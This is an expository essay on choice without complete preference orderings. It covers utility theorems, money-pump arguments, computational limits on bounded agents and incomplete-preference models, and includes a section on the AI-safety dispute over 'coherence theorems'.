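# Choosing without a complete preference ordering, and the limits that computation sets on bounded agents

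## What a preference ordering is, and what an algorithm can do

A preference ordering is a ranking of options by the relation "at least as good as". Decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to, normally starts from an agent whose ranking covers everything it might have to choose between. A theorist can then assign a number to each option and describe the agent as choosing the option with the highest number. But people often cannot rank a career in law against a career in music, and many committees and computer programs choose by a procedure that isn't based on a ranking. Even an agent with a ranking may fail to find its top option if the agent is bounded, meaning that it has finite time, memory and computing power for each decision. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about how much of the standard theory still applies given missing or incomplete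 rankings and limited computation, partly because "preference", "coherent" and "computable in practice" each have several meanings.

### Rankings, ties and gaps

Ines has job offers from a law firm, an orchestra and a school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) takes "at least as good as" as the basic relation and uses it to define strict preference and indifference. Ines strictly prefers the firm to the school if she ranks the firm at least as good as the school but not the other way round. She is indifferent between them if she ranks each at least as good as the other. Her ranking is an ordering only if it is transitive, which means that if she ranks the orchestra at least as good as the firm, and the firm at least as good as the school, she also ranks the orchestra at least as good as the school. It is complete if it covers every pair of offers.

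A complete ordering can contain ties but no gaps. Two jobs are incomparable for Ines (many philosophers write "incommensurable") when she prefers neither and yet is not indifferent. Ties and gaps look alike at first, because in both cases she answers "neither" when someone asks which job she prefers. The small-improvement test separates them:

1. Ines has no preference between the firm and the orchestra.
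2. The firm adds £1,000 to the salary, and she prefers the new legal offer to the old one.
3. She compares the new legal offer with the orchestra.

If she had been indifferent between the old offer and the orchestra in step 1, transitivity would require her to prefer the new offer to the orchestra in step 3, because she prefers it to the old one. So if she still prefers neither, she was not indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates the argument with Joseph Raz's choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and mentions a version for preferences that R. Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa. Coin tosses provide cruder evidence for the same conclusion. Tossing a coin seems reasonable between equally good options, as Messerli and Reuter remark, but few people would choose a career that way.

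The test can indicate a gap where there is none. Suppose Ines values the firm at 10, the orchestra at 10.5 and the improved legal offer at 11.2, but notices only differences larger than 1. She will prefer the new legal offer to the old one and have no preference between the orchestra and either, just as she would if there were a gap. A larger raise can distinguish the two cases. If her threshold is fixed, she must prefer the legal offer to the orchestra once the raise is worth more than twice that threshold. If £10,000 leaves her as undecided as £1,000 did, a failure to notice small differences is a poor explanation.

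Philosophers have other readings of the pattern. John Broome holds that one job may be better, or the two may be equal, with no determinate fact about which is the case. Ruth Chang holds that the jobs stand in a fourth relation, "on a par", beyond better, worse and equal. Others suspect that Ines doesn't know enough about the two careers. These readings matter more for understanding what value is than for modelling Ines, since none of them gives her a complete ordering to consult when she has to answer the firm.

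### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a preferred outcome always gets the higher number and tied outcomes get equal numbers. Any complete ordering of finitely many outcomes has a utility function, which can be built by numbering the outcomes from least to most preferred. With uncountably many outcomes, a utility function may not exist, as Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. If an ordering leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, the preferred outcome can still get the higher number, but a higher number no longer implies a preference.

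Numbers of this kind don't measure how much Ines prefers one job to another. To measure that, decision theorists use lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with stated probabilities. We can assume for the moment that she ranks all three offers, with the orchestra first, the firm second and the school last. We can then set the school at 0 and the orchestra at 100, and find the lottery between those two that she considers exactly as good as the firm for certain. If that lottery gives the orchestra a 60% chance, the firm gets 60.

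Suppose the orchestra's offer depends on a final audition that she has a 50% chance of passing. She must answer the firm before the audition, and if she turns it down and then fails, she will have only the school. The expected utility of waiting is the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. That is below 60, so she should take the firm's offer. At a 70% chance she should wait. If her ranking has a gap, there may be no single probability at which her preference switches, only a range (from 40% to 80%, say) in which she prefers neither waiting nor taking the firm's offer, and the calculation has no single number to start from.

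Utility in this sense is a numerical record of preferences. Before Vilfredo Pareto, economists mostly thought utility was a quantity of pleasure that caused people's preferences. Pareto objected that nobody could measure it. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, instead derived utility from preferences that satisfy certain conditions, called axioms.

### What choices reveal

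A menu is the set of options available in one decision. A choice rule maps each menu (or list, or sequence) to what the agent takes from it, regardless of what produces the choice. Two examples are taking the option the agent ranks highest and taking the first offer that is good enough, which economists call satisficing.

Much of the theory depends on contraction consistency, the condition that an agent who would choose an option from a large menu would still choose it if some of the other options were removed. If Ines chooses the orchestra from all three offers, she should still choose it when the school withdraws. Amartya Sen gave examples of sensible people violating the condition. A polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket but takes an apple when there is also an orange. The guest's choices satisfy the condition if "an apple" and "the last apple" count as different options,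 but someone who may redescribe options freely can make any choices look consistent.

Suppose an observer watches Ines choose from every menu of two or three offers. If she takes the orchestra whenever she can, and the firm over the school, a single ordering accounts for all her choices. But she may compare jobs two at a time and take whichever wins on more criteria. From best to worst, she ranks them firm, orchestra, school on pay; orchestra, school, firm on interest; and school, firm, orchestra on security. The firm then beats the orchestra, the orchestra beats the school, and the school beats the firm, each by two criteria to one. No transitive ranking produces those three choices, although the procedure looks reasonable.

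Gaps in a preference ordering are harder to detect from choices. Suppose Ines finds every maximal option acceptable, meaning every option to which she strictly prefers nothing else on the menu. Offered the firm and the orchestra, she accepts either. When the improved legal offer is added, the old legal offer is no longer acceptable, but the orchestra still is. This cannot happen with a complete ordering, because two options that tie at the top of a small menu must be either both acceptable or both unacceptable in a larger one. Her choices still satisfy contraction consistency, so an observer who checks only that condition will miss the gap. An observer who sees a single pick from each menu will probably miss it as well.

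### Whose ranking it is

A program that accepts job offers on behalf of clients might always take the first in alphabetical order. Its choices would reveal a complete ordering (firm, orchestra, school), though it never weighs one job against another. People arguing about preference often confuse three rankings. The first is an ordering in the agent's mind, which the program lacks and Ines may have. The second is the ordering that an observer infers from the agent's choices; revealed utility is any utility function that would reproduce those choices. The third is the standard that a designer applies from outside, which here might be how long clients stay in their posts. The objective function is what the agent or its designer in fact wants to maximise, and revealed utility need not match it.

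Economists have argued for decades about whether preferences are anything more than the ordering inferred from choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer treat preferences as summaries of choice and leave mental processes to psychologists. Daniel Hausman replies that preferences are states of mind that combine with beliefs to produce choices. Hausman's view is more convincing where beliefs matter. If Ines picks the firm because she wrongly thinks the orchestra is about to fold, her choice shows little about which job she would rather have.

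An agent can also lack a fixed ordering for different reasons. Its ranking may have gaps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides into those that reflection would close in one way, those that it could close in several ways, and those that nothing closes, such as someone's inability to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. Filling in missing comparisons would help with gaps, but it would not help Ines when she counts criteria, because she already answers every pairwise question promptly. Her answers form a cycle, so no ranking generates them. A third agent might have one complete ranking on Monday and a different one on Friday, or build a ranking only when asked. The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued in 1993 that people construct overall preferences on the spot, influenced by how the question is put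 to them. Robert Nozick held a similar view about reasons, that deciding "not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them".

### Coherent in which sense

In one sense, an agent is coherent if a precise model represents its choices. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) uses a standard of this kind, under which choices are rational if they come from maximising a possibly incomplete preference relation. The standard allows an agent to leave some options unranked, but not to have cyclic preferences.

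Other writers mean safety from avoidable loss. Their usual example is the money pump, a series of trades, known in advance, that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have kept for free. Ines, with her cyclic preferences, might start with the orchestra post and pay £10 to swap it for the firm, £10 to swap the firm for the school, and £10 to swap the school for the orchestra. She would then have the same post she started with and £30 less. The argument depends on her paying for each swap regardless of her earlier trades, which a person who remembers those trades might well refuse to do.

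An agent can also choose well by an outside standard. For a person, the nearest candidate is welfare, but accounts differ over whether welfare consists in material conditions, satisfied wishes or a state of mind.

An agent can be coherent in one of these senses and not in another. The alphabetical program follows a complete ordering, and no cycle of trades can exploit it, but it will send a gifted clarinettist to a law firm because it ranks jobs alphabetically. Ines has a gap in her preferences, so no single utility function fits them, but she may still end up in a job that suits her. We therefore learn little from a proof that an agent is incoherent unless we know which sense of coherence it uses.

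### What an algorithm can do

Expected utility theory specifies which option to choose, but not how to find it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, stresses that habits, plans and rules of thumb can all lead an agent to the best option without any calculation. The theory's idealised agent also reasons without spending time or effort. If offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds, it would answer "181 and 457" at once because the answer follows from arithmetic it already accepts, whereas a bounded agent would have to work it out.

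An algorithm is a list of instructions that completes a task when a person or machine carries them out mechanically. Alan Turing defined this idea precisely in 1936 with an imaginary device, the Turing machine. It has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square and, following a fixed table, writes a symbol, moves one square and enters a new state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, most computer scientists accept that any task an algorithm can do can also be done by a Turing machine. A task is computable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer, however long it takes. A proof that no Turing machine can perform a task therefore shows that no computer can perform it, whatever its speed or memory.

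*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson 2011) compares two problems that are easy to confuse. The first comes from David Hilbert, who hoped for a procedure that would decide whether any mathematical statement is true or false. Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can do this even for the narrower question of what follows in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. (The halting problem, whether a given program ever stops, is also uncomputable.) The second problem is whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. With a two-symbol alphabet, a machine can solve the second problem by checking all 2^*n* strings of length *n*, but at *n* = 1,000 the search would take far longer than the stars will last.

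Ines's three offers raise neither difficulty. They form only seven non-empty menus, and a short table could store a choice for each. Uncomputability arises only when a single algorithm must handle infinitely many possible inputs, but even a finite problem can take too long to solve. Suppose the firm lets Ines decide yes or no on each clause of her contract, and a computer examines a billion complete contracts per second.

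| Yes-or-no decisions | Combinations | Time to examine them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 1,125,899,906,842,624 | about 13 days |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10^30 | about 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster would gain her about ten more clauses in the same time.

A problem can have a large number of combinations and still be easy to solve. If every clause adds or subtracts a fixed value regardless of the others, Ines can decide each one separately, so a hundred clauses need only a hundred small decisions. Ten candidates can be paired with ten jobs in 3,628,800 ways, yet a quick method can determine whether everyone can have a job they qualify for. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's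 description, such as *n*² or *n*³. The number of steps in an exhaustive search grows like 2^*n*, doubling with each added decision.

For many problems, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm, although anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a jigsaw, which may take a very long time to solve but only a glance to check. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Ines faces an NP-hard problem if she wants a method that determines, for any list of demands, whether some contract satisfies them all, where each demand either requires at least one of three items ("a pension, a car or a bonus") or forbids three items from coming together ("not travel, night shifts and weekend work all at once").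 Most experts believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it. Showing that a problem is NP-hard is therefore strong evidence that it is intractable, whereas showing that a problem is uncomputable proves that no algorithm can solve it.

NP-hardness also describes the worst case. Tetris is NP-hard because someone can design block sequences that encode difficult logic problems, but ordinary players never meet these sequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that an algorithm that takes *n*^1000 steps counts as tractable but is useless in practice. It also notes that for some NP-hard problems, a polynomial-time algorithm can come within a fixed factor of the best answer. For example, given a network, such an algorithm can find a set of points that touches every link and is at most twice as large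 as the smallest such set.

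## The view that coherent choice requires a complete ordering

Most decision theorists set aside how much computation an agent needs when they ask what makes it coherent. The orthodox view is that a coherent agent ranks every option it could be offered, including lotteries, and that its ranking satisfies a short list of axioms. On this view, an agent with gaps or cycles in its ranking has made a mistake, much like someone with contradictory beliefs. The case for the view combines theorems connecting the axioms to expected utility with separate arguments that an agent ought to satisfy the axioms. Critics mostly accept the theorems but dispute these arguments.

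### The four axioms

In their usual modern form, the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern apply to lotteries. Write *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z for a lottery that yields X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. Ines, with her offers from the firm, the orchestra and the school, satisfies the axioms if the following hold for all lotteries X, Y and Z over the three jobs:

1. Completeness: her ranking covers every pair of lotteries, not only every pair of jobs.
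2. Transitivity: the condition already given for jobs holds for lotteries too.
3. Independence: if she strictly prefers X to Y, she strictly prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if she strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there are probabilities *p* and *q* strictly between 0 and 1 such that she strictly prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to Y, and Y to *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z.

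Independence means that if Ines prefers the orchestra to the firm, she also prefers a coin toss between the orchestra and the school to a coin toss between the firm and the school. Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every risk of it, however small, for the sake of something better.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function *u* represents its preferences in the following sense. The agent ranks X at least as good as Y exactly when

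Σ *p*_X(*o*) *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *p*_Y(*o*) *u*(*o*),

where *p*_X(*o*) is the probability that X yields outcome *o*, and each sum runs over all outcomes.

The proof turns every lottery into a chance of the best outcome. Suppose again that Ines considers the firm exactly as good as a 60% chance of the orchestra with the school otherwise. The axioms let her substitute that lottery for the firm wherever the firm appears. A lottery with a 50% chance of the firm, a 20% chance of the orchestra and a 30% chance of the school then becomes a 50% chance of the orchestra (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2), with the school otherwise. That 50% is the lottery's expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and she prefers whichever lottery has the higher percentage. The proof needs completeness at the first step, because a gap in her preferences can leave the firm with no equally good lottery.

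The theorem therefore divides agents into those with an expected-utility representation and those without one. It gives nobody a reason to belong to the first group, and it doesn't involve trades or losses. Someone with gaps in her preferences can accept every line of the proof. Michael Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences* (2025), gives a historical explanation of why economists lack a reason for completeness. Nineteenth-century economists thought that all goods give pleasure, so an agent could compare any two by asking which gives more. Later economists dropped the assumption about pleasure and kept the complete ranking, but they had no psychological account of how an agent would arrive at it.

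### Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem

Ines rarely knows the probabilities she faces. In 1954 Leonard Savage derived them from preferences too. His agent ranks acts. An act assigns an outcome to every state of the world, and a state describes everything relevant that the agent is unsure about. If the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, the agent ranks acts by expected utility for some probability distribution over states and some utility function over outcomes.

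Completeness is again an assumption, and it requires more here. With ten states and three outcomes, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible acts, and so about 1.7 billion pairs to compare. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, object that the agent may never think of many of these acts. They prove a representation theorem without completeness, but it replaces the single probability distribution and utility function with sets of them.

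The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, is more closely related to acting well. A policy specifies what an agent will do after each possible observation. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some distribution that gives every circumstance a positive probability.

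Suppose Ines can spend the spring practising, reading law, or dividing her time between the two. Practising is worth 6 to her if the orchestra keeps its public grant and 2 if it doesn't. Reading law is worth 2 if the orchestra keeps the grant and 6 if it doesn't, and dividing her time is worth 3 either way. Whatever the probability of the grant, either practising or reading law has an expected utility of at least 4, so dividing her time is never best. It is also dominated, because choosing between the other two plans by a fair coin toss has an expected utility of 4 whether or not the orchestra keeps the grant.

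This does connect expected utility with avoiding waste, but the 6s, 3s and 2s are utilities, which Ines has only if she already ranks the outcomes completely.

### The argument from forced choice

Completeness can seem too obvious to need a defence. Ines has to answer the firm by Friday, and not answering counts as refusing, so she will choose something even if she says she can't compare the jobs. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists should define preference by choice and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, eliminate "reference to mental states altogether". By this definition, Ines ranks whatever she picks at least as high as what she rejects. Since she would pick something from any pair, her ranking is complete.

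Mandler replies that "preference" can't mean the same thing throughout the orthodox argument. If it means a judgement about which option is better for Ines, transitivity is plausible, but she may have no judgement about some pairs. If it means what she would choose when she has to choose, completeness is automatic, but there is little reason to expect transitivity.

*Non-transitivity with no irrationality* (2007), a blog post on Mandler's argument, illustrates the second half with a woman who cares about both comfort and the environment and has no settled view of how to trade them off. She inherits a scooter and doesn't bother to exchange it for a bike. In another city, with the same money and no scooter, she buys a bike. She also has no settled preference between a bike and a car, but she always takes a scooter over a car because she thinks it is better in both respects. Let "at least as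 good as" mean that she chooses the first option over the second in at least some circumstances. Then the car is at least as good as the bike, and the bike is at least as good as the scooter, but the car is not at least as good as the scooter. Her choices violate transitivity, but they have done her no harm.

She avoids harm only because she tends to keep what she has. If she swapped the scooter for a bike one month and the bike for a car the next, she would end up with a car, even though she always chooses a scooter over a car. Mandler accepts that agents who lack preference judgements can't choose arbitrarily without endangering the goals they do have, and says that staying with the status quo is the most obvious protection. Many behavioural economists say instead that people's preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that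 this treats the scooter's owner and the bike's owner as different agents, so nobody can tell whether a trade made her better off.

A defender of the orthodox view can make the weaker claim that deliberation should end with a complete ordering, even if it doesn't start with one. Ines may have gaps in her ranking on Monday, but she must close them by Friday or she will be unable to choose. Yet all she has to do by Friday is pick a job. If she tosses a coin and signs with the firm, she has decided without discovering that the firm is at least as good as the orchestra. Mandler's reply therefore succeeds against the argument from forced choice, but it leaves open whether choosing without a ranking will make an agent worse off later.

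### The cyclic money pump

The best-known attempt to show that it will pay is the kind of money pump that cost Ines £30. It goes back to an example that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson tells a version with three contracts for a university post. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. A candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige matters more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary matters more to her than the prestige. She holds A, and the dean charges $1 for each swap.

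| Offer | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | $3 |

She accepts each offer because she would pay more than a dollar to swap the contract she holds for the new one. She ends up with A again and has lost $3.

This only works if the candidate judges each swap as if it were her only choice, is willing to pay something for whatever she prefers, and doesn't anticipate the later offers. Gustafsson himself finds the example unconvincing because of the last condition. Losing money to someone who knows more than you needn't be irrational, and a candidate who knows all three offers in advance can protect herself.

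She does so by backward induction, working out her last choice first. If she held B at the third offer, she would pay for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and $3 poorer, while refusing it would leave her with C and $1 poorer. She prefers C at that price, so she would refuse. The first offer is then in effect a choice between C for $1 and A for nothing. She takes C and stops there, with a contract she prefers to the one she started with.

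Gustafsson repairs the argument by having the dean ask for money at the start. The dean announces the following offers, and the series ends as soon as the candidate accepts one:

1. She may pay $1 and keep A.
2. If she refuses, she may swap A for B free of charge.
3. If she refuses again, she may swap A for C free of charge.

If she reached the third offer, she would accept it, since she prefers C to A. She would therefore accept the second offer, because refusing it would leave her with C, and she prefers B to C. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with B. She prefers A to B even at a cost of $1, so she pays. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, and she knew this when she paid. If adding a small sum to every option doesn't change her preferences, a longer series of offers can cost her more than a million dollars.

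An exploiter could also defeat the candidate's foresight by repeating the offers she refuses. But that argument works only if she would keep choosing rationally, and trust herself to do so, even after an irrational choice. In the version where she pays at the start, the choice that backward induction recommends ends the series, so Gustafsson has to assume only that she is rational, and trusts her own rationality, at offers she could reach without a mistake.

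One objection is that paying the $1 is sensible, because she can't make her later self refuse the other offers. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational given her preferences, but he faults the preferences. Another objection is that getting A when she could have had it for nothing might be a different and worse outcome than getting A at the same price without that option. As with the dinner guest's last apple, any behaviour could be excused if outcomes could be redescribed freely, so Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if an agent may rationally care about the difference.

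The argument is weaker as advice about how to act well. Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in any possible situation, however unlikely, and he says he isn't trying to show that preferences without cycles are useful. A candidate who will never meet such a dean can accept that her cyclic preferences are irrational and still lose nothing by having them.

Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only cyclic preferences. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but can't compare A with C, violates transitivity without having cyclic preferences. Ines's gap between the firm and the orchestra doesn't involve a cycle either. Gustafsson needs a separate money pump against gaps, and in that one the agent's preferences permit the losing trades but don't require them.

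### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

People who work on AI safety disagreed publicly about the difference between a theorem and the case for its axioms. Several had argued that certain "coherence theorems" show that an agent without an expected-utility representation is liable to pursue dominated strategies. They expected advanced AI systems to avoid such strategies, and concluded that these systems would behave as expected-utility maximisers.

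In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that there are no such theorems. The results of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that preferences must be complete. Money pumps also concern losses, but they are arguments with disputable assumptions rather than theorems. Thornley added that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

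Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of coherence arguments, answered that Thornley had confused representation theorems with coherence theorems. He cared about whether an agent gives up things it wants, not whether a utility function fits it. He proposed using money pumps to supply the missing assumptions. An agent caught in a cycle pays a penny for each swap, and an agent with no preference between two goods should not object to swapping them in whichever direction completes a cycle. He asked for a concrete example of an incoherent agent that is not dominated, and compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which avoids domination only because it has no preferences.

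Thornley's example was an agent that prefers A to a slightly worse A−, but can't rank either of them against B. Such an agent can refuse A− once it has passed up A, even though its preferences alone would permit the trade. Yudkowsky's proposal works only if an agent accepts any swap between options it can't rank, which is an assumption about its choice rule and doesn't follow from the complete class theorem. Another participant pointed out that Thornley's agent also needs assumptions, since it must know the trades in advance, reason backwards and keep to its policy. Thornley agreed with this, and also that an agent with a single gap in its preferences would behave almost like an expected-utility maximiser, but said that one with many gaps might behave quite differently.

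For an agent that already has utilities, avoiding dominated policies is equivalent to maximising expected utility. "Coherence theorem" is a reasonable name for that result, though the name matters little. Thornley is right that the cited theorems don't establish the conclusion about AI systems, because the theorems assume that preferences are complete.

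## The view that a partial ordering is enough

Many theorists keep the other axioms and drop completeness. The agent then has a partial ordering, which is transitive but may leave some pairs of options unranked. As Lederman (2023) recounts in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, the economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He thought other axioms also described real people badly, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as an ideal.

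A gap in preferences differs from a contradiction in beliefs, though defenders of completeness liken the two. Someone with contradictory beliefs can resolve the contradiction by giving one of them up, but Ines can close the gap between the firm and the orchestra only by forming a new preference. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, doubts that anyone could offer her a reason to form one. Suppose neither job is better for her, they aren't equally good, and she knows this. If a friend urges her to prefer one anyway, she can answer that her preferences already match the facts.

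That argument depends on the claim that some options really are neither better than, worse than, nor equal in value to others. Joseph Raz defends this claim for careers. The economist Truman Bewley instead attributes gaps in the ordering to ignorance, since an agent who doesn't know the odds may have no grounds for settling on one exact probability.

### Incomparable, on a par or indeterminate

Raz, Chang and Broome all accept that a small improvement often fails to settle a hard choice, but they explain it differently. Raz holds that the firm and the orchestra are incomparable, and that there is nothing more to say about which is better. Chang thinks they are comparable, because being on a par is itself a way of comparing. Parity isn't transitive, since the old legal offer can be on a par with the orchestra, and the orchestra with the improved legal offer, even though the improved offer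 is better than the old one.

Chang's best-known argument for parity compares Mozart with a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, running from a talentless one to Michelangelo. Mozart was plainly more creative than the talentless painter. If one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, though neither seems more creative and a slight improvement to either wouldn't settle the matter. The premise about small steps is doubtful, because the same kind of reasoning would "prove" that removing one grain at a time never destroys a heap.

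Parity is also a relation between the jobs, and it does not depend on how Ines feels about them. Doody (2021), in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, uses "ambivalence" only for the chooser's state of mind, which may or may not correspond to a belief about the options' value. Ines could be ambivalent between two jobs even if one is better for her.

On Broome's view, an apparent gap in the ranking may be an indeterminacy, like whether a man with thinning hair is bald. If so, every way of making the ranking precise would produce a complete ordering.

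Whether preferences are incomplete or only indeterminate matters for money pumps. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but doesn't prefer A to C. If her ranking is complete, she ranks C at least as high as A, so a small bonus will get her to swap A for C. She will then trade C for B and B for A, as in the cyclic pump. If she doesn't rank A and C against each other, a small bonus may not get her to make the first swap. Gustafsson concludes that this argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete, even if they may be indeterminate.

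### Sets of utility functions and sets of probabilities

One utility function can't represent a gap, but several functions that disagree can. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without completeness. Their agent's preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence. They also satisfy a form of continuity: if *p* is the limit of a series of lotteries, *q* is the limit of another, and each lottery in the first series is at least as good as its partner in the second, then *p* is at least as good as *q*. For such an agent there is a set *U* of utility functions such that *p* is at least as good as *q* exactly when

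Σ *p*(*o*) *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *q*(*o*) *u*(*o*) for every *u* in *U*.

The agent strictly prefers *p* if, in addition, at least one function gives *p* a higher expected utility. If all the functions give the two lotteries equal expected utility, the agent is indifferent. If some give *p* the higher expected utility and others give it to *q*, the ordering has a gap, and the agent does not rank the two lotteries.

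With finitely many outcomes, the proof is geometric. Independence makes the comparison between two lotteries depend only on the difference *p* − *q* between their lists of probabilities. The differences for which *p* is at least as good as *q* form a convex cone, a set that contains the sums and positive multiples of its members. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary, so a collection of linear inequalities can describe it. Each inequality gives one utility function. The theorem extends to infinitely many outcomes if they form a compact set, a technical condition that unlimited quantities of two goods don't meet.

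Bewley's 1986 model has a single utility function and a set of probabilities. The agent prefers one act to another only if its expected utility is higher under every probability in the set. In the example of Ines's plans for the spring, suppose she can say only that the orchestra's chance of keeping its grant lies between 40% and 70%. As the chance rises across that range, the expected utility of practising (6 with the grant, 2 without) rises from 3.6 to 4.8, and that of reading law (2 with, 6 without) falls from 4.4 to 3.2. She prefers both to dividing her time, which is worth 3 either way, but has no preference between practising and reading law.

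Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok model incompleteness in an agent's tastes, while Bewley models it in the agent's beliefs. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure the two separately. The distinction matters in practice because news about the grant could close a gap in Ines's beliefs but wouldn't settle how she should weigh pay against interest.

### Choosing when nothing is best

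Suppose two utility functions represent Ines's preferences over jobs, one emphasising pay and the other interest. The firm scores 8 on the pay function and 2 on the interest function, the orchestra scores 2 and 8, and the school scores 1 on both. She prefers each of the firm and the orchestra to the school. Both are maximal, because she prefers no job to either of them. But neither is best, because neither scores at least as high as the other on both functions.

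The simplest rule lets her take any maximal option. Isaac Levi proposed a stricter one, E-admissibility, which lets her take an option only if it is best under at least one function in the set. With these numbers, both rules allow the firm and the orchestra and exclude the school. The two rules can give different results if the school improves its offer.

| School's score on both functions | Maximal? | Best under the pay or interest function? | Best under some weighted average of the two? |
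|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes |

The school scores 4 on both pay and interest. It beats the firm on interest and the orchestra on pay, so it is maximal. But any weighted average of the two functions gives the firm or the orchestra at least 5, so the school is never best and is not E-admissible.

The last row shows a difficulty for Levi's rule. If one option is at least as good as another under both functions, it is also at least as good under every average of them, so adding the averages to the set doesn't change Ines's preferences. But adding them makes the school admissible at 6, because an equal-weight average gives the firm and the orchestra only 5 each. To apply E-admissibility, she therefore has to know more than her preferences between the options.

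Lederman objects to Levi's rule for a different reason. With the school at 4, the rule lets Ines choose it over either the firm or the orchestra when only two jobs are available, but not when all three are. It seems odd to rule out an option that she may choose over each alternative alone. The rule is easier to defend if her ranking is complete but indeterminate, because every way of making it precise then puts something above the school, and by choosing the school she is certain to miss her best option. If the jobs are truly incomparable, there is no best option to miss.

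Bewley suggested that an agent should keep the status quo unless it strictly prefers an alternative. If Ines already teaches at the improved school or already works for the firm, she stays where she is. This gives her a definite answer without a complete ranking, but the answer depends on where she starts. Whether gaps in a ranking leave an agent worse off over a series of choices is a separate dispute. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley argues that such gaps are compatible with rationality over time.

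### Hare's case

The set-of-utilities model evaluates risky choices by comparing expected utilities. Even so, people who accept gaps in preferences can disagree about a simple gamble over incomparable prizes, as a puzzle in *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) shows. Suppose a fair coin toss has determined which of two sealed envelopes contains the legal contract and which the orchestra's. Someone then adds £1,000 to the contract in the right-hand envelope. Ines may keep one envelope.

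| Envelope | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Firm | Orchestra |
| Right | Orchestra + £1,000 | Firm + £1,000 |

The argument for the right-hand envelope is that she has a 50% chance of each job either way, and each job comes with more money if she picks that envelope. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance.

But whichever way the coin fell, Ines wouldn't prefer the contract on the right to the one on the left, because £1,000 doesn't settle her choice between the two careers. She knows now that she would have no preference if she saw inside both envelopes. So it seems she may take either.

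Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that an agent needn't always share the attitudes she would have with full information. For example, one bet on a coin might pay the better prize on heads, and another might pay it on tails. She should be indifferent between the bets before she learns how the coin landed, although she will certainly not be indifferent afterwards.

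Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for the right-hand envelope. Ines is coin-flip indifferent between two prizes if, in a fair toss for them, she doesn't mind which prize goes with heads. Francis and Gustafsson show that this relation is transitive. Their proof starts with a gamble that gives X, Z and Y in three equally likely states. It then swaps two prizes at a time to reach Y, Z, X, then Z, Y, X, and finally Z, X, Y. Each swap leaves the prize in one state unchanged, and they assume that a state in which two gambles give the same prize makes no difference to which is better. If Ines is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, she is therefore indifferent at every step. The first and last gambles differ only in that X and Z have traded places, so she is also coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

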